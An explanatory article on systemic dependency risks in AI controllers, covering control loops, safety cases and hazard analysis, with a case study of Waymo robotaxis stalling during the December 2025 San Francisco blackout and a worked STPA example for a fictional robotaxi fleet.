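# Reviewing AI controllers for systemic dependency risks

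## What AI controllers are and what they depend on

An AI controller is an artificial intelligence system whose outputs change the state of a process, either directly or through a person who acts on its advice. Examples include the software that drives a robotaxi, a program that warns nurses about patients who may be developing an infection, and software that sets the pumps in a water plant. All of them need things they do not produce, such as sensor readings, electricity, a network connection or a person who steps in when the controller gets stuck. Over time, other people and systems arrange their work around the controller. Engineers say that one part of a system has a dependency on another when it can do its job only if the other part does.

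Systemic dependency risk is the risk of harm from dependencies among a controller, other systems, people and organisations when nobody has examined those dependencies together. The harm can occur even when every part works as its makers intended. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a pioneer of system safety, told the trade magazine Control that more and more accidents happen "even though nothing failed". She attributed this to the design of systems and how their parts interact, a problem that software makes worse.

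### The control loop

A room thermostat shows how any controller works. The thermostat is the controller, and the room is the process it controls. The thermostat's commands switch the boiler on or off, and a thermometer supplies the feedback. To get from feedback to command, the controller uses an internal picture of the process, which engineers call the process model. Teaching slides by Thomas (2018), an MIT engineer, divide this model into the current state of the process, the ways that state can change, and the relations that must hold between the variables. A thermostat's model is small, containing only that the room is at 18 degrees and that a burning boiler makes it warmer.

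If someone puts a lamp under the thermostat, the room goes cold even though every part is working. The thermometer correctly measures the lamp-warmed air at 22 degrees, so the thermostat follows its rule and leaves the boiler off. Its internal picture no longer matches the room. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare name this mismatch as a frequent source of accidents. They also list the ways a command can be unsafe: the controller withholds a command that safety requires, gives a dangerous one, gives a good one too early or too late, or stops it too soon or keeps it up too long.

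The chapter *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's work to AI and derives four conditions from the control loop. The controller needs a goal that includes the safety limits, a means of changing the process it controls, a way of observing that process, and a model of it. A person who supervises the controller also needs a model of the controller's behaviour.

An engineer can read the rule another engineer wrote for the thermostat, but a controller learned from data has no such rule. Training adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs score well on examples, and whatever model of the process the controller has lies somewhere in those numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, therefore treat machine-learning components as untrusted black boxes. Engineers can trust conventional software because they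 know exactly how it works, but they don't know this about machine-learning components. Training makes bad outputs less likely but, as Dobbe points out, cannot guarantee their absence.

Testing has to fill this gap but can fill only part of it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, give fewer than one failure per billion hours as an example of a target for critical systems. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of running for T hours without one is e^(−λT). At a rate of one per billion hours, that chance falls to 5 per cent only after about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years. Ten thousand identical machines would have to run for 34 years without a single failure, with no change to their software or surroundings. For a target of one failure in 10,000 hours, the same calculation gives 30,000 hours, which a hundred machines can run in under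 two weeks. Testing can therefore establish modest claims, but Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, note that researchers had shown by 1993 that it cannot establish the demanding ones alone.

### Four kinds of dependency

The thermostat with the lamp had a misleading input, and dependence on inputs is the most familiar kind of dependency. Controllers need sensors, maps, clocks, power and data connections. A farm tractor that steers by satellite positioning, for example, can go off course if the signal is distorted.

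Controllers also depend on people to back them up. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver assistance on drove into a lorry trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing its driver, Joshua Brown. Brown was Autopilot's fallback, meaning the person or system that takes over when a controller fails or requests intervention.

Controllers can also share suppliers, relying on the same cloud company, maps or underlying AI model. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers at airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. Bloomfield and Rushby cite this crash when asking how AI companies distribute their updates. They concede that update distribution is mundane compared with the newest AI capabilities, but assessors still have to count it as a source of risk.

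Finally, people and systems come to rely on the controller. Dutch officials used statistical risk profiles to decide where to look for fraud. A system of this sort played a part in the childcare benefits scandal, which Dobbe recounts. The authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, and many fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or cars.

Reliance also contributed to Brown's death. The car depended on him to catch its mistakes, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Autopilot's design let him rely on it too much and stay disengaged from driving for long stretches.

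### Common cause and tight coupling

Tesla initially said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky before the crash. On that account, one condition caused both the controller and its fallback, the driver, to fail. Engineers call this a common cause, meaning one event that disables or overloads several parts assumed to be independent. But the NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a lorry crossing its path, so the bright sky is a poor explanation for Autopilot's part in the failure.

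Suppose a controller and its backup each fail on one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both are down together on one day in a million. But if a tenth of each one's failures come from a common cause, such as a power supply they share, both are down on about one day in ten thousand, a hundred times as often. Testing either one alone would not reveal this, because it would still fail on one day in a thousand. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a second system of a different design makes an installation more reliable, but they consider it very difficult to say by how much, because engineers cannot simply assume that failures are independent.

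Two parts are tightly coupled when a disturbance in one reaches the other before anyone can step in. A house takes hours to cool, which leaves time to find the cause, but a car at 110 kilometres an hour covers about 30 metres every second, which leaves very little. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that when a system is tightly coupled and its parts interact in many ways, small faults can grow into catastrophes, and that such accidents are in a sense normal. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude from this that mechanisms meant to make a system resilient should loosen the coupling, not add to it. For example, a supplier can send an update to one machine in a hundred and wait a day before updating the rest, because a fault in an update sent to every machine within the hour could reach them all before anyone can stop it.

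### Hazards and safety cases

A hazard is a system state that leads to harm under bad but plausible conditions. For example, driving too close to the car in front is a hazard because it can cause a crash if that car brakes. With this definition, which comes from Leveson, designers focus on states they can keep the system out of rather than on things they cannot control, such as other people's braking.

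Hazard analysis is the systematic search for hazards and the ways they can arise. In one method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts define the purpose of the analysis, model who controls what, identify unsafe commands, and then look for the scenarios behind them (Thomas, 2024). The search seldom ends after one round. For example, if engineers add a fire suppression system to an aircraft's electronics bay, they have to ask what happens when it fails.

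Bloomfield and Rushby divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps, from describing the environment, through analyzing hazards and setting safety requirements, to checking the finished product and making an overall case for its safety. They write that no modern aircraft accident came from a failure to check that the software met its safety requirements. They trace the failures to an earlier step, establishing that the requirements dealt with all the hazards. They present this as a summary of long experience and give no table of accidents, but if they are right, the main concern is software that passes every test against requirements that miss a hazard.

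A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. (Many engineers say "assurance case", which also covers properties other than safety.) In a hypothetical public swimming pool, a learned controller on a remote server sets the speed of the chlorine pump. At full speed, the pump raises the chlorine level by 0.01 milligrams per litre each minute. A simple guard with its own sensor shuts the pump off when the level reaches 0.2 milligrams per litre below the legal limit.

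| Part of the case | At the pool |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chlorine level stays below the legal limit while the pool is open. |
| Argument | Whatever the controller commands, the guard stops the pump in time. The margin of 0.2 milligrams leaves 20 minutes for the shut-off command to arrive. |
| Evidence | Staff ran the pump at full speed fifty times, and each time the guard stopped it within a minute. |
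| Assumption | The building's network, which an outside contractor runs, is never down for as long as 20 minutes. |

The assumption that the network will work is weak because the staff do not run the network, and they ran all fifty tests on days when it worked. An outage would also be a common cause of two failures. It could cut the controller off from its sensor while the pump is running, and it would block the guard's command. Once somebody has written the assumption down, the pool can fix the problem cheaply by fitting a pump that stops whenever it loses contact with the guard.

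*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends safety cases partly to bring assumptions about the context to light. It also proposes that manufacturers build their cases on those of their suppliers, so the pool's operator could ask the contractor for a case about the network. Bloomfield and Rushby warn of complacency and confirmation bias in making safety cases. They add "defeaters", which are recorded doubts that a reviewer can raise about any step of the argument. The case is unfinished until somebody has refuted each doubt or accepted it as a remaining risk.

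### Why tests of the model are not enough

Dobbe starts from Leveson's lesson that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". The pool's controller could pass all its own tests while the pool remained dangerous, or it could fail every week without hurting anyone as long as the guard worked.

Testing a model shows which outputs follow from which inputs. But a hazard is a state of the model together with the people, machines and institutions around it, and the same output can be harmless in one setting and ruinous in another. Safety is therefore a property of the whole system (engineers call such a property emergent), and nobody can establish it by testing the model alone.

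Dobbe gives the example of software that predicts crime. Developers can adjust the model until it meets a statistical measure of fairness. But if the police then make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, the model is retrained on those arrests and the bias returns from outside the model. In the Dutch benefits scandal, all four conditions of the control loop were unmet or went wrong. Officials acted on the system's output, the inputs were illegitimate, the system had no information about what a false accusation does to a household, and there were no safeguards. Dobbe argues that if the designers had included the finances and health of wrongly accused families in their model of the process, they could have arrived at a constraint that ruled out unjustified condemnation, with legal protection for people who disputed the verdict.

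Aviation regulators already apply this principle. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and looks at software only in its role within a specific aircraft.

Dobbe picked these cases to illustrate the argument, so they are weak evidence of how often AI accidents start outside the model. The conclusion doesn't depend on that frequency, because it follows from what a hazard is. Deciding where the system ends is harder. Dobbe advises including the conditions designers have some control over and dealing with the rest through institutions. For a controller that shares a cloud supplier with half a city, much is left to institutions, and no particular one may be responsible for it.

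### Safe AI and the safe use of AI

Other engineers try to make the AI component itself trustworthy. If only a neural network can recognise a pedestrian, somebody has to assess how well it does so. One method is AMLAS, proposed by Hawkins and colleagues in 2021, in which developers work through six stages and gather evidence about a machine-learning component while they build it. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) describes considerable remaining gaps between what engineers can show for autonomous AI systems and for conventional safety-critical ones, and suggests that extending existing methods may reduce them.

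Winther and Fredriksen doubt that this is the best use of the effort. Black-box tests give too little assurance, so engineers must constrain the AI until they can understand it, and they lose some of the performance they wanted it for. They think it is far better to keep the AI out of the safety function. A car's adaptive cruise control can use AI freely because collision avoidance handles safety and can run on radar or laser ranging with simple rules. If the AI misbehaves, the safety layer cuts in and the owner has an unreliable car, which is better than a dangerous one.

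Where a plant has no separate safety layer, engineers can add a monitor that hands control back to the plant's conventional control logic. They then have to show that the monitor detects problems and hands over in time, that the conventional logic can keep the plant safe from that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make that logic fail. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing the advice that language models give in industry, traces this idea to earlier "Simplex" designs, in which a controller that is hard to verify may run only while a trusted module can keep the system safe or switch to a verified fallback.

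Such a design depends entirely on claims about dependencies, and it is easy to add new dependencies without noticing. For lane keeping, Winther and Fredriksen suggest a radiating cable under the road, which a car could follow with a few lines of basic code. This would remove the AI from lane keeping, but it would also make every car dependent on whoever lays and maintains the cable.

John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, and his co-author Robin Bloomfield say the choice depends on how much of the system is AI. A self-driving car contains a lot of conventional engineering, so designers can surround its AI parts with guards, although a guard that has to see the road may need AI of its own. With software built for one purpose, such as logistics, engineers can still identify the hazards and work out how dependable each part must be. This is harder when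 the system is little more than a wrapper around a large language model. Conventional software can check some of the answers, but much of the checking will probably need more AI. For general-purpose agents that write code or deal with customers, it is difficult even to specify a correct result.

The closer a system is to that end, the more its developers tend to rely on making the model itself safe. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is inherently hard and gives little credible assurance, because a language model has huge numbers of individually rare defects and further training will miss some of them. They want external checks across the whole range, but by their own description those checks are weakest where the AI does most of the system's work. Neither approach therefore offers much yet for general-purpose agents. University of York guidance is accordingly cautious about making safe behaviour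 depend on generative AI, and calls for laboratory research, common standards and specialised safety analyses first.

### Who reviews, when, and what makes the review recur

Under either approach, someone has to examine the controller, its guards, its suppliers and its surroundings together, and the first question about any AI controller is who will do this. An independent assessor is a reviewer who did not build the system and does not answer to those who did. In traditional critical systems, the required degree of independence varies with how much is at stake. At the swimming pool, an independent assessor would also need access to the contractor's network.

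If the review takes place before launch, designers can still replace the pump. After launch, reviewers have data from real use, but by then the staff may have stopped measuring chlorine by hand.

A review trigger is a change, event or date, such as the contractor's decision to replace the network equipment, that obliges someone to repeat the review. In-service monitoring collects operating data to test whether the safety case's assumptions still hold, and it can reveal changes that nobody announced. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats such monitoring as pressing for AI agents, which retain information between sessions and take in outside material, and so may drift from their approved behaviour. It recommends checks while the agent runs and saved states that operators can restore. According to *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), most research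 on such monitoring specifies local safeguards without connecting them to the system's requirements or to the records an auditor would need. A monitor's alarm leads to a new review only if someone has the duty to reopen the safety case.

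## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and robotaxis from Waymo, the US market leader, began to stop in the streets. Fortune (2025) described videos in which some cars stopped at a junction with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle of it and drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo reported no broken part and said the cars recognised most of the dark signals. It attributed the problem to the number of cars that needed help from the same human staff at once.

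### How the cars get help

Software drives Waymo's cars, with nobody at the wheel or steering remotely. When a car meets something ambiguous, the software can send a question to a remote assistance agent, who looks at the scene and replies with information or a suggested path that the software can use or reject. In its letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo wrote that an answer takes seconds on average and that the software resolves most of its questions before an agent replies. After each request, the agent returns to a shared pool and takes the next request from any car. About 70 agents are on duty at any time, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars in six US cities.

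Waymo programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes the car also asks a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's first account of the blackout, explains that the company introduced these checks early on "out of an abundance of caution". They had worked well in smaller outages.

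### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

Most of the timeline comes from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid passenger services. Waymo (2026) wrote one, and the city's transport agency (SFMTA) wrote the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), on behalf of itself and the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

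The first traffic signals went dark at about noon. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. But according to city records, firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 PM found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for the crews behind them. At about 3 PM Waymo began calling cars back to its depots because the power had failed at its facilities too.

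At about 5 PM the requests for confirmation rose far above usual. The agents fell behind, and some of the cars waiting for an answer stood still at dark junctions. At 5:14 PM dispatchers sent an ambulance towards Natoma Street and 7th Street, and a stationary Waymo car blocked its way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28, and again at 5:55 to ask when a crew would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32 firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue. The city messaged the robotaxi companies twice to keep their cars out of the area, but a Waymo car blocked one of the fire crews. A dispatcher was still on hold at 5:53.

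Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 PM and had its cars park or return to the depots. That didn't clear the streets at once, and the city received more reports between 6 and 8 PM than at any other time that day. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

### Why a careful rule jammed the streets

The rule is sensible for one car, because waiting a few seconds for a second opinion does almost no harm, while driving wrongly into a junction with no working lights could kill someone. But the rule works only if an agent is free, and agents stay free only if the cars need help at different times.

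Suppose a hypothetical fleet has 600 cars, each of which sends one request an hour, or ten a minute across the fleet. Ten agents who need half a minute per request can answer 20 a minute. If a blackout makes every moving car send three requests an hour, the fleet starts sending 30 a minute. The queue then grows until 200 cars are stopped, because the 400 still moving send only 20 requests a minute, which the agents can answer. At that point, a third of the fleet is stationary at any moment, and each car waits ten minutes per request. An engineer who tested one car at three requests an hour would have seen every answer arrive within half a minute.

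The problem is worse on a real street, because a stationary car holds up the traffic behind it. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he pointed out that someone may have to free particular cars before others can move, which is difficult for a company that treats each car as independent. He also speculated, before Waymo had given its explanation, that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests cope badly when requests outnumber agents, so that delays spiral.

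The blackout was what engineers call a common cause. It increased the number of requests from the cars and also added to the workload of the firefighters and police officers who move a stuck robotaxi when nobody from the company comes. The city's 911 operators took 3,978 calls that day, against an average of 2,785, and the fire department received 801, against 507. Waymo's representatives later told a city hearing that the surge in requests from the cars had also slowed answers on the first responder hotline, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. The same bottleneck therefore delayed both help for the cars and the city's reports about them.

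Waymo told Markey that a car cut off from remote assistance can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. On 20 December, however, the agents were reachable but busy, and Waymo's own filing describes cars that wait until an agent has dealt with the request. Other companies describe different designs. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, told Markey that its lorry makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway, if an agent fails to respond for any reason. The robotaxi company Zoox said it tracks how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary. These are the companies' own descriptions, but Zoox's approach has the advantage of tying the number of cars to the number of people who can help them.

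Smith thinks the stops also raise the question of what counts as a "minimal risk condition", the engineering term for the state a driverless car reaches when it cannot continue. For four years he has pushed for the industry's classification of automated driving to set a minimum standard for that state. If a car simply pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, he says, it arguably belongs at level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, because a level 4 system has to reach an acceptable state by itself.

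### Two sets of figures

| Measure, 20 December 2025 | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 PM | 829 | Waymo |
| Dark signals crossed | more than 7,000 | Waymo |
| Stops of two minutes or more | 1,593 | Waymo |
| Share of those stops that ended with the car driving on by itself | over 96% | Waymo |
| Reported incidents with robotaxis, 2 PM to midnight | 42 (6 on the previous Saturday) | SFMTA |
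| Incidents in which a Waymo car blocked public transport | 7 | SFMTA |
| Dispatchers' calls to Waymo's hotline | 31, for 2 hours 36 minutes in all | SFMTA |

The CPUC defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that an expert would have to review each stop to be sure the help was necessary. It adds that some of the 1,593 stops were caused by erratic drivers, congested merges and the general traffic jam rather than dark signals. The total is therefore an upper limit for long stops at dark signals. It is also a count of stops, not cars. The County Transportation Authority wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo counted only 829 in the area.

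A car that drove on after 40 minutes counts the same towards the 96 per cent as one that drove on after two minutes, so the figure is less reassuring than it looks. Crews had to retrieve the rest of the cars manually. The County Transportation Authority reports at least 63 retrievals, and Waymo says some of those cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

The city's figures are probably too low, because its staff were busy with the emergency and wrote little down. Transit controllers described more incidents than they recorded. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders moved its cars, while the city documented at least four. Still, the comparison of 42 incidents with 6 is rough, since a blackout disrupts all traffic and the count depends on who called. The city concedes that it cannot cleanly separate the effect of the robotaxis from that of the outage.

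The cases with a specific time and place are better evidence, especially the one involving the ambulance. The hotline records are also hard to dismiss. An emergency department employee spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold, and the mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

### Who had examined the fleet

Two state agencies had approved Waymo's service, and the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains how they divide the work. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads. A company describes the conditions its cars can handle, and the DMV issues a permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death. The company needs new approval for certain changes, such as a larger service area.

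The CPUC regulates passenger service. It requires a passenger safety plan, in which the company explains how riders will find the right car, get in and out, reach support and make complaints. It first approved Waymo's driverless service in August 2023 and approved expansions in 2024 and 2025.

A jam across a whole fleet might count as an unreasonable risk under the DMV's test, but it is hard to detect by examining how a car drives. The required contents of the passenger plan mostly concern the people in the car rather than an ambulance blocked behind it. City officials know the most about ambulances but have no vote in either approval.

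In November 2025, a month before the blackout, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, an outside testing and certification company, had completed two audits. In one, the auditors examined how Waymo manages its safety case, meaning how it creates claims, finds evidence and maintains the process. They read policy documents, interviewed staff and compared their findings with two published standards.

The other audit, by TÜV SÜD, covered remote assistance itself. The auditors reviewed training and working practices and spent several days watching operations at a site. Waymo told Markey that they also looked at cybersecurity and checked that the agents advise the cars and do not drive them. They found that the programme followed SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023), a 25-page industry guideline. According to its publisher's summary, the guideline defines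 the tasks of remote assistance, gives examples of situations that prompt a request and offers suggestions on training.

Neither that summary nor Waymo's two descriptions of the audit mention what happens when hundreds of cars send requests at once. TÜV SÜD may have examined this, but nothing public shows that the audit covered it. An auditor could have correctly found every agent well trained and every exchange sound, and the queue on 20 December would still have been just as long. The industry's next guideline on the subject, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026), came out eight months after the blackout and again concerns the training, qualification and performance of remote assistants.

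### The warning of 8 June 2025

TÜV SÜD reviewed Waymo's programme for working with first responders, and Waymo (2024) announced in December that it was the first in the industry to pass such a review. Six months later, on 8 June 2025, San Francisco activated its emergency operations centre and sent the robotaxi companies several messages to avoid an area. Dispatchers rang Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. The city describes the incident in a footnote to its February 2026 filing.

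There were also more general warnings. In late 2024 a federal advisory committee on transport, since disbanded, recommended scenario planning and contingency plans for emergencies. Smith and another legal scholar, Matthew Wansley, called for emergency planning to cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews, roads blocked by robotaxis, and a population that depends on them.

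The June incident could have triggered a review. It showed that the hotline could fail during an emergency much smaller than a citywide blackout, and Waymo and the state then had six months to find out why. The growth of the fleet could also have triggered one. After the blackout, Waymo said it was refining its confirmation checks "to match our current scale", which implies that it had kept a rule from its early days while the number of cars relying on it multiplied. If somebody had recorded in the safety case that an agent answers within seconds, and the fleet size for which this was true, the assumption would have come up for review as the company added cars.

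### What Waymo changed and what the city asked for

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. It could also mark a whole region as blacked out, giving cars there more context so that they send fewer requests. At the city hearing on 2 March, Waymo apologised and described more training for emergency hotline staff and a system for prioritising problems.

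Marking a region as blacked out reduces the number of questions, which addresses the cause of the problem more directly than adding people to answer them. But it helps only with blackouts, and it adds a dependency, since marking a region wrongly would affect every car in it.

Waymo told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that needed a new rule. It argued that its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals, that it had already identified the improvements to make, and that a team of incident managers was on duty around the clock.

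The city still wants the CPUC and the DMV to require every company to write an emergency plan suited to the size of its driverless fleet and to consult the affected agencies on the draft. Companies would test the plan with those agencies in tabletop exercises and, on request, on the road, and update it when the fleet or the service area grows. The city wants the plans to match fleet size because "systemic risk increases as vehicle volume increases". It has in mind a much larger emergency than the blackout, such as an earthquake like the one in 1906, with gas fires and evacuation routes that have to stay open. The city says it doesn't want to rely on goodwill because, in its experience, companies cooperate best with local agencies while a permit decision is pending.

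Smith and Wansley's *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) proposes that regulators should at some point require robotaxi companies, alone or together, to be able to meet the demand for transport in an emergency. On 20 December Waymo's last resort was to stop carrying passengers, which was tolerable because most people in San Francisco had another way to get home. If robotaxis drive the alternatives out of business, suspending the service will itself leave people stranded. Smith and Wansley also expect competition to help, since companies with independently developed driving systems could provide some redundancy, but a blackout would still hit all of these companies on the same day.

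### The dispute over data

At a conference with the CPUC on 9 January 2026, Waymo claimed that its stoppage data was confidential. Three weeks later it voluntarily released the totals but kept the claim for its regular reports. The CPUC receives those reports, but the city cannot see how long each stop lasted or where it happened. The city wants the CPUC to reject such claims for stops on public roads. It also offers to review the data with the companies, because planners often base exercises on past events.

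Staffing figures are just as hard to get. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies he wrote to refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Waymo argued that these numbers would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. It also withheld its incident records and internal policies, including the ratio of remote operators to cars, citing competitive harm and a risk to national security. At the March hearing, it declined to tell the city's supervisors that ratio, how long stationary cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have more capacity. The figures it did give Markey imply about one agent on duty for every 43 cars.

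That ratio isn't enough to explain the jam. If all 7,000 crossings of dark signals had fallen within two hours and each had produced one request, the agents would have received about 58 requests a minute. Seventy agents who took half a minute per request could have answered 140. So perhaps far fewer agents were available for this task, or the answers took much longer, or cars stuck in traffic sent many more requests. The system that assigned requests to agents may also have failed, as Smith suspected. Each of these problems has a different remedy, and an outside reviewer would need the withheld data to tell them apart.

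### The Fourth of July gridlock and the rules since

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people went to San Francisco's waterfront for the fireworks. There was no blackout, and officials had planned ahead with a geofence, a digital boundary meant to manage traffic. Robotaxis still stalled in traffic lanes, and some reportedly ran out of battery, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. City shuttle buses and the tow trucks heading to the stalled cars got stuck in the same congestion, and some removals took three to four hours.

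It isn't clear whether a shortage of remote staff played any part that night, and Waymo had not commented when CBS News published its article. Waymo's improvements for blackouts did not apply to a fireworks show, and the cars again blocked streets that the rescuers depended on. Mayor Daniel Lurie, who had supported robotaxis, asked the state to make companies keep disabled cars out of traffic lanes, adapt their service during emergencies, share live data with the city, and show through testing that their cars can handle large public events.

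A California law, AB 1777, already covered how robotaxis and their operators must deal with first responders at emergency scenes, including geofences and communication. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. Pho (2026) reported in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* that Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards on 28 July meant to stop robotaxis from blocking first responders and backing up intersections.

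Meanwhile, Waymo's expansion went through. The DMV had approved new areas in Northern and Southern California and a new vehicle, the Ojai, on 21 November 2025, a month before the blackout. Waymo then needed the CPUC to accept an updated passenger safety plan. San Diego's transit agency protested that robotaxis could block its buses and trolley tracks, citing what had happened in San Francisco. The commission's staff ruled the protest out of scope. They wrote that the DMV was responsible for judging whether the cars operate safely on the road, and that wider policy belonged in the commission's open rulemaking, where San Francisco had asked for emergency plans.

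In May, the staff asked Waymo for more information on how it protects riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its incident teams and how it communicates with riders, and the staff found the answer sufficient. They approved the expansion on 14 August 2026 and attached no conditions about emergency plans, joint exercises or the number of remote staff. Waymo could begin carrying paying passengers in the new areas the same day.

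## A hazard analysis of a robotaxi fleet, step by step

By the end of 2025, Waymo's service had passed several reviews, each of a single part, such as the driving, the passenger service or the training of remote agents. STPA, the hazard analysis that looks for unsafe commands, can examine such parts together in four steps.

The fleet in this example and all its figures are fictional. The fleet has 800 cars and 20 remote agents. Its cars sometimes send an agent a request to confirm that they may cross a junction where the traffic lights are dark, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout.

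### Losses and hazards

A loss is an outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), which adapts STPA for AI, defines a loss broadly as the violation or disregard of something a stakeholder values. For the fleet, the losses might be a collision that injures someone (L1), harm to someone because an ambulance or fire crew arrives late (L2), and people being unable to get home (L3). The list depends on who writes it. A robotaxi company working alone would certainly include L1 but might not think of L2.

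The analysts then name the states of the system that can lead to these losses. Two are enough here:

- **H1:** A car moves into the path of another road user. This can lead to L1.
- **H2:** Cars stand still where they block traffic. This can lead to all three losses.

H2 is a hazard even on an empty street at night, where a stopped car may delay nobody, because the next vehicle to need the lane could be an ambulance. Waiting for confirmation makes a car less likely to cause H1 but more likely to cause H2, so a company that considers only collisions will tend to make its cars wait.

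The blackout is one of the bad conditions in which the fleet still has to avoid H1 and H2. It is not a hazard in this analysis because a robotaxi company cannot stop a substation from catching fire.

### The control structure

A control structure is a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands going down and feedback coming up. The table gives this information for the fleet, starting with the regulator.

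| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| State regulator | The company | Grant a permit; set conditions | Periodic reports, complaints |
| City dispatchers | Emergency crews and, by request, the fleet | Send a crew; ask the company to clear a street | Emergency calls, crews' radios, the company's hotline |
| Fleet operations | All the cars and the agents' shifts | Take cars off the road; call in more agents | A map of the cars, the average answer time |
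| Remote agent | One car at a time | Confirm that the car may cross; suggest a path | The car's question and camera pictures |
| Car's software | Steering and brakes | Go; stop | Cameras, radar, the agent's reply |

Some of these commands are weak. The car's software can reject an agent's suggestion, and the dispatchers can only ask the company to clear a street. These commands still belong in the diagram because the outcome depends on them.

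The feedback column already shows some problems. Fleet operations sees the average time for answered requests, which leaves out every car that is still waiting. Dispatchers learn where the robotaxis have stopped only from their own crews or by phoning the company. The regulator receives nothing about the agents' workload.

Google's engineers have had similar results with software. Holthaus writes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that most developers design the path for commands thoughtfully but spend little or no time on the feedback. In one Google analysis, the diagram had only four boxes (10 to 15 is typical for a Google system), and the team immediately noticed that one controller lacked the information it needed for its decisions. Software engineers more often draw diagrams of how data moves between programs, which do not distinguish commands from feedback.

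### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. To explain why context matters, Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025), in *STPA for Software Systems*, ask engineers whether "use butter knife" is a safe instruction. The answer depends on what the knife is for. A full entry in the list therefore names the controller, the command, how the command goes wrong, the context and the resulting hazard.

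The next table examines two of the fleet's ten commands.

| How the command is unsafe | Remote agent: "You may cross" | Fleet operations: "Leave the road" |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not answer while the car waits in a traffic lane (H2). | Operations leaves every car in service while requests exceed what the agents can answer (H2). |
| Given | The agent confirms while another vehicle is entering the junction (H1). | Operations sends cars back along a street that fire crews need (H2). |
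| Mistimed | The agent confirms after the scene has changed (H1). | Operations gives the order only after cars have blocked the junctions (H2). |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | The car still relies on the confirmation at the next junction (H1). | Operations returns cars to service before the traffic lights work again (H2). |

At this stage the analysts don't ask how likely an entry is or whether a safeguard already exists. The first row even includes a manager who leaves every car in service, although the manager has made no mistake that anyone would report and may not know there is a decision to make.

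### Loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains why an unsafe control action might occur, or why a safe command might have no effect. An article by Google's reliability engineers, which the computing association USENIX published in December 2024, sorts scenarios by where the trouble lies. Suppose that requests have outrun the agents and all 800 cars are still on the street:

- **The controller:** The duty manager sees the queue but expects it to clear, as it did in every earlier outage.
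- **The feedback:** The manager's screen shows a normal average answer time because it leaves out the cars that are still waiting.
- **The path of the command:** The manager orders the cars off the road, but a car that is waiting for confirmation cannot act on the order until an agent replies.
- **The controlled process:** The cars receive the order but cannot leave because other stationary cars hem them in.

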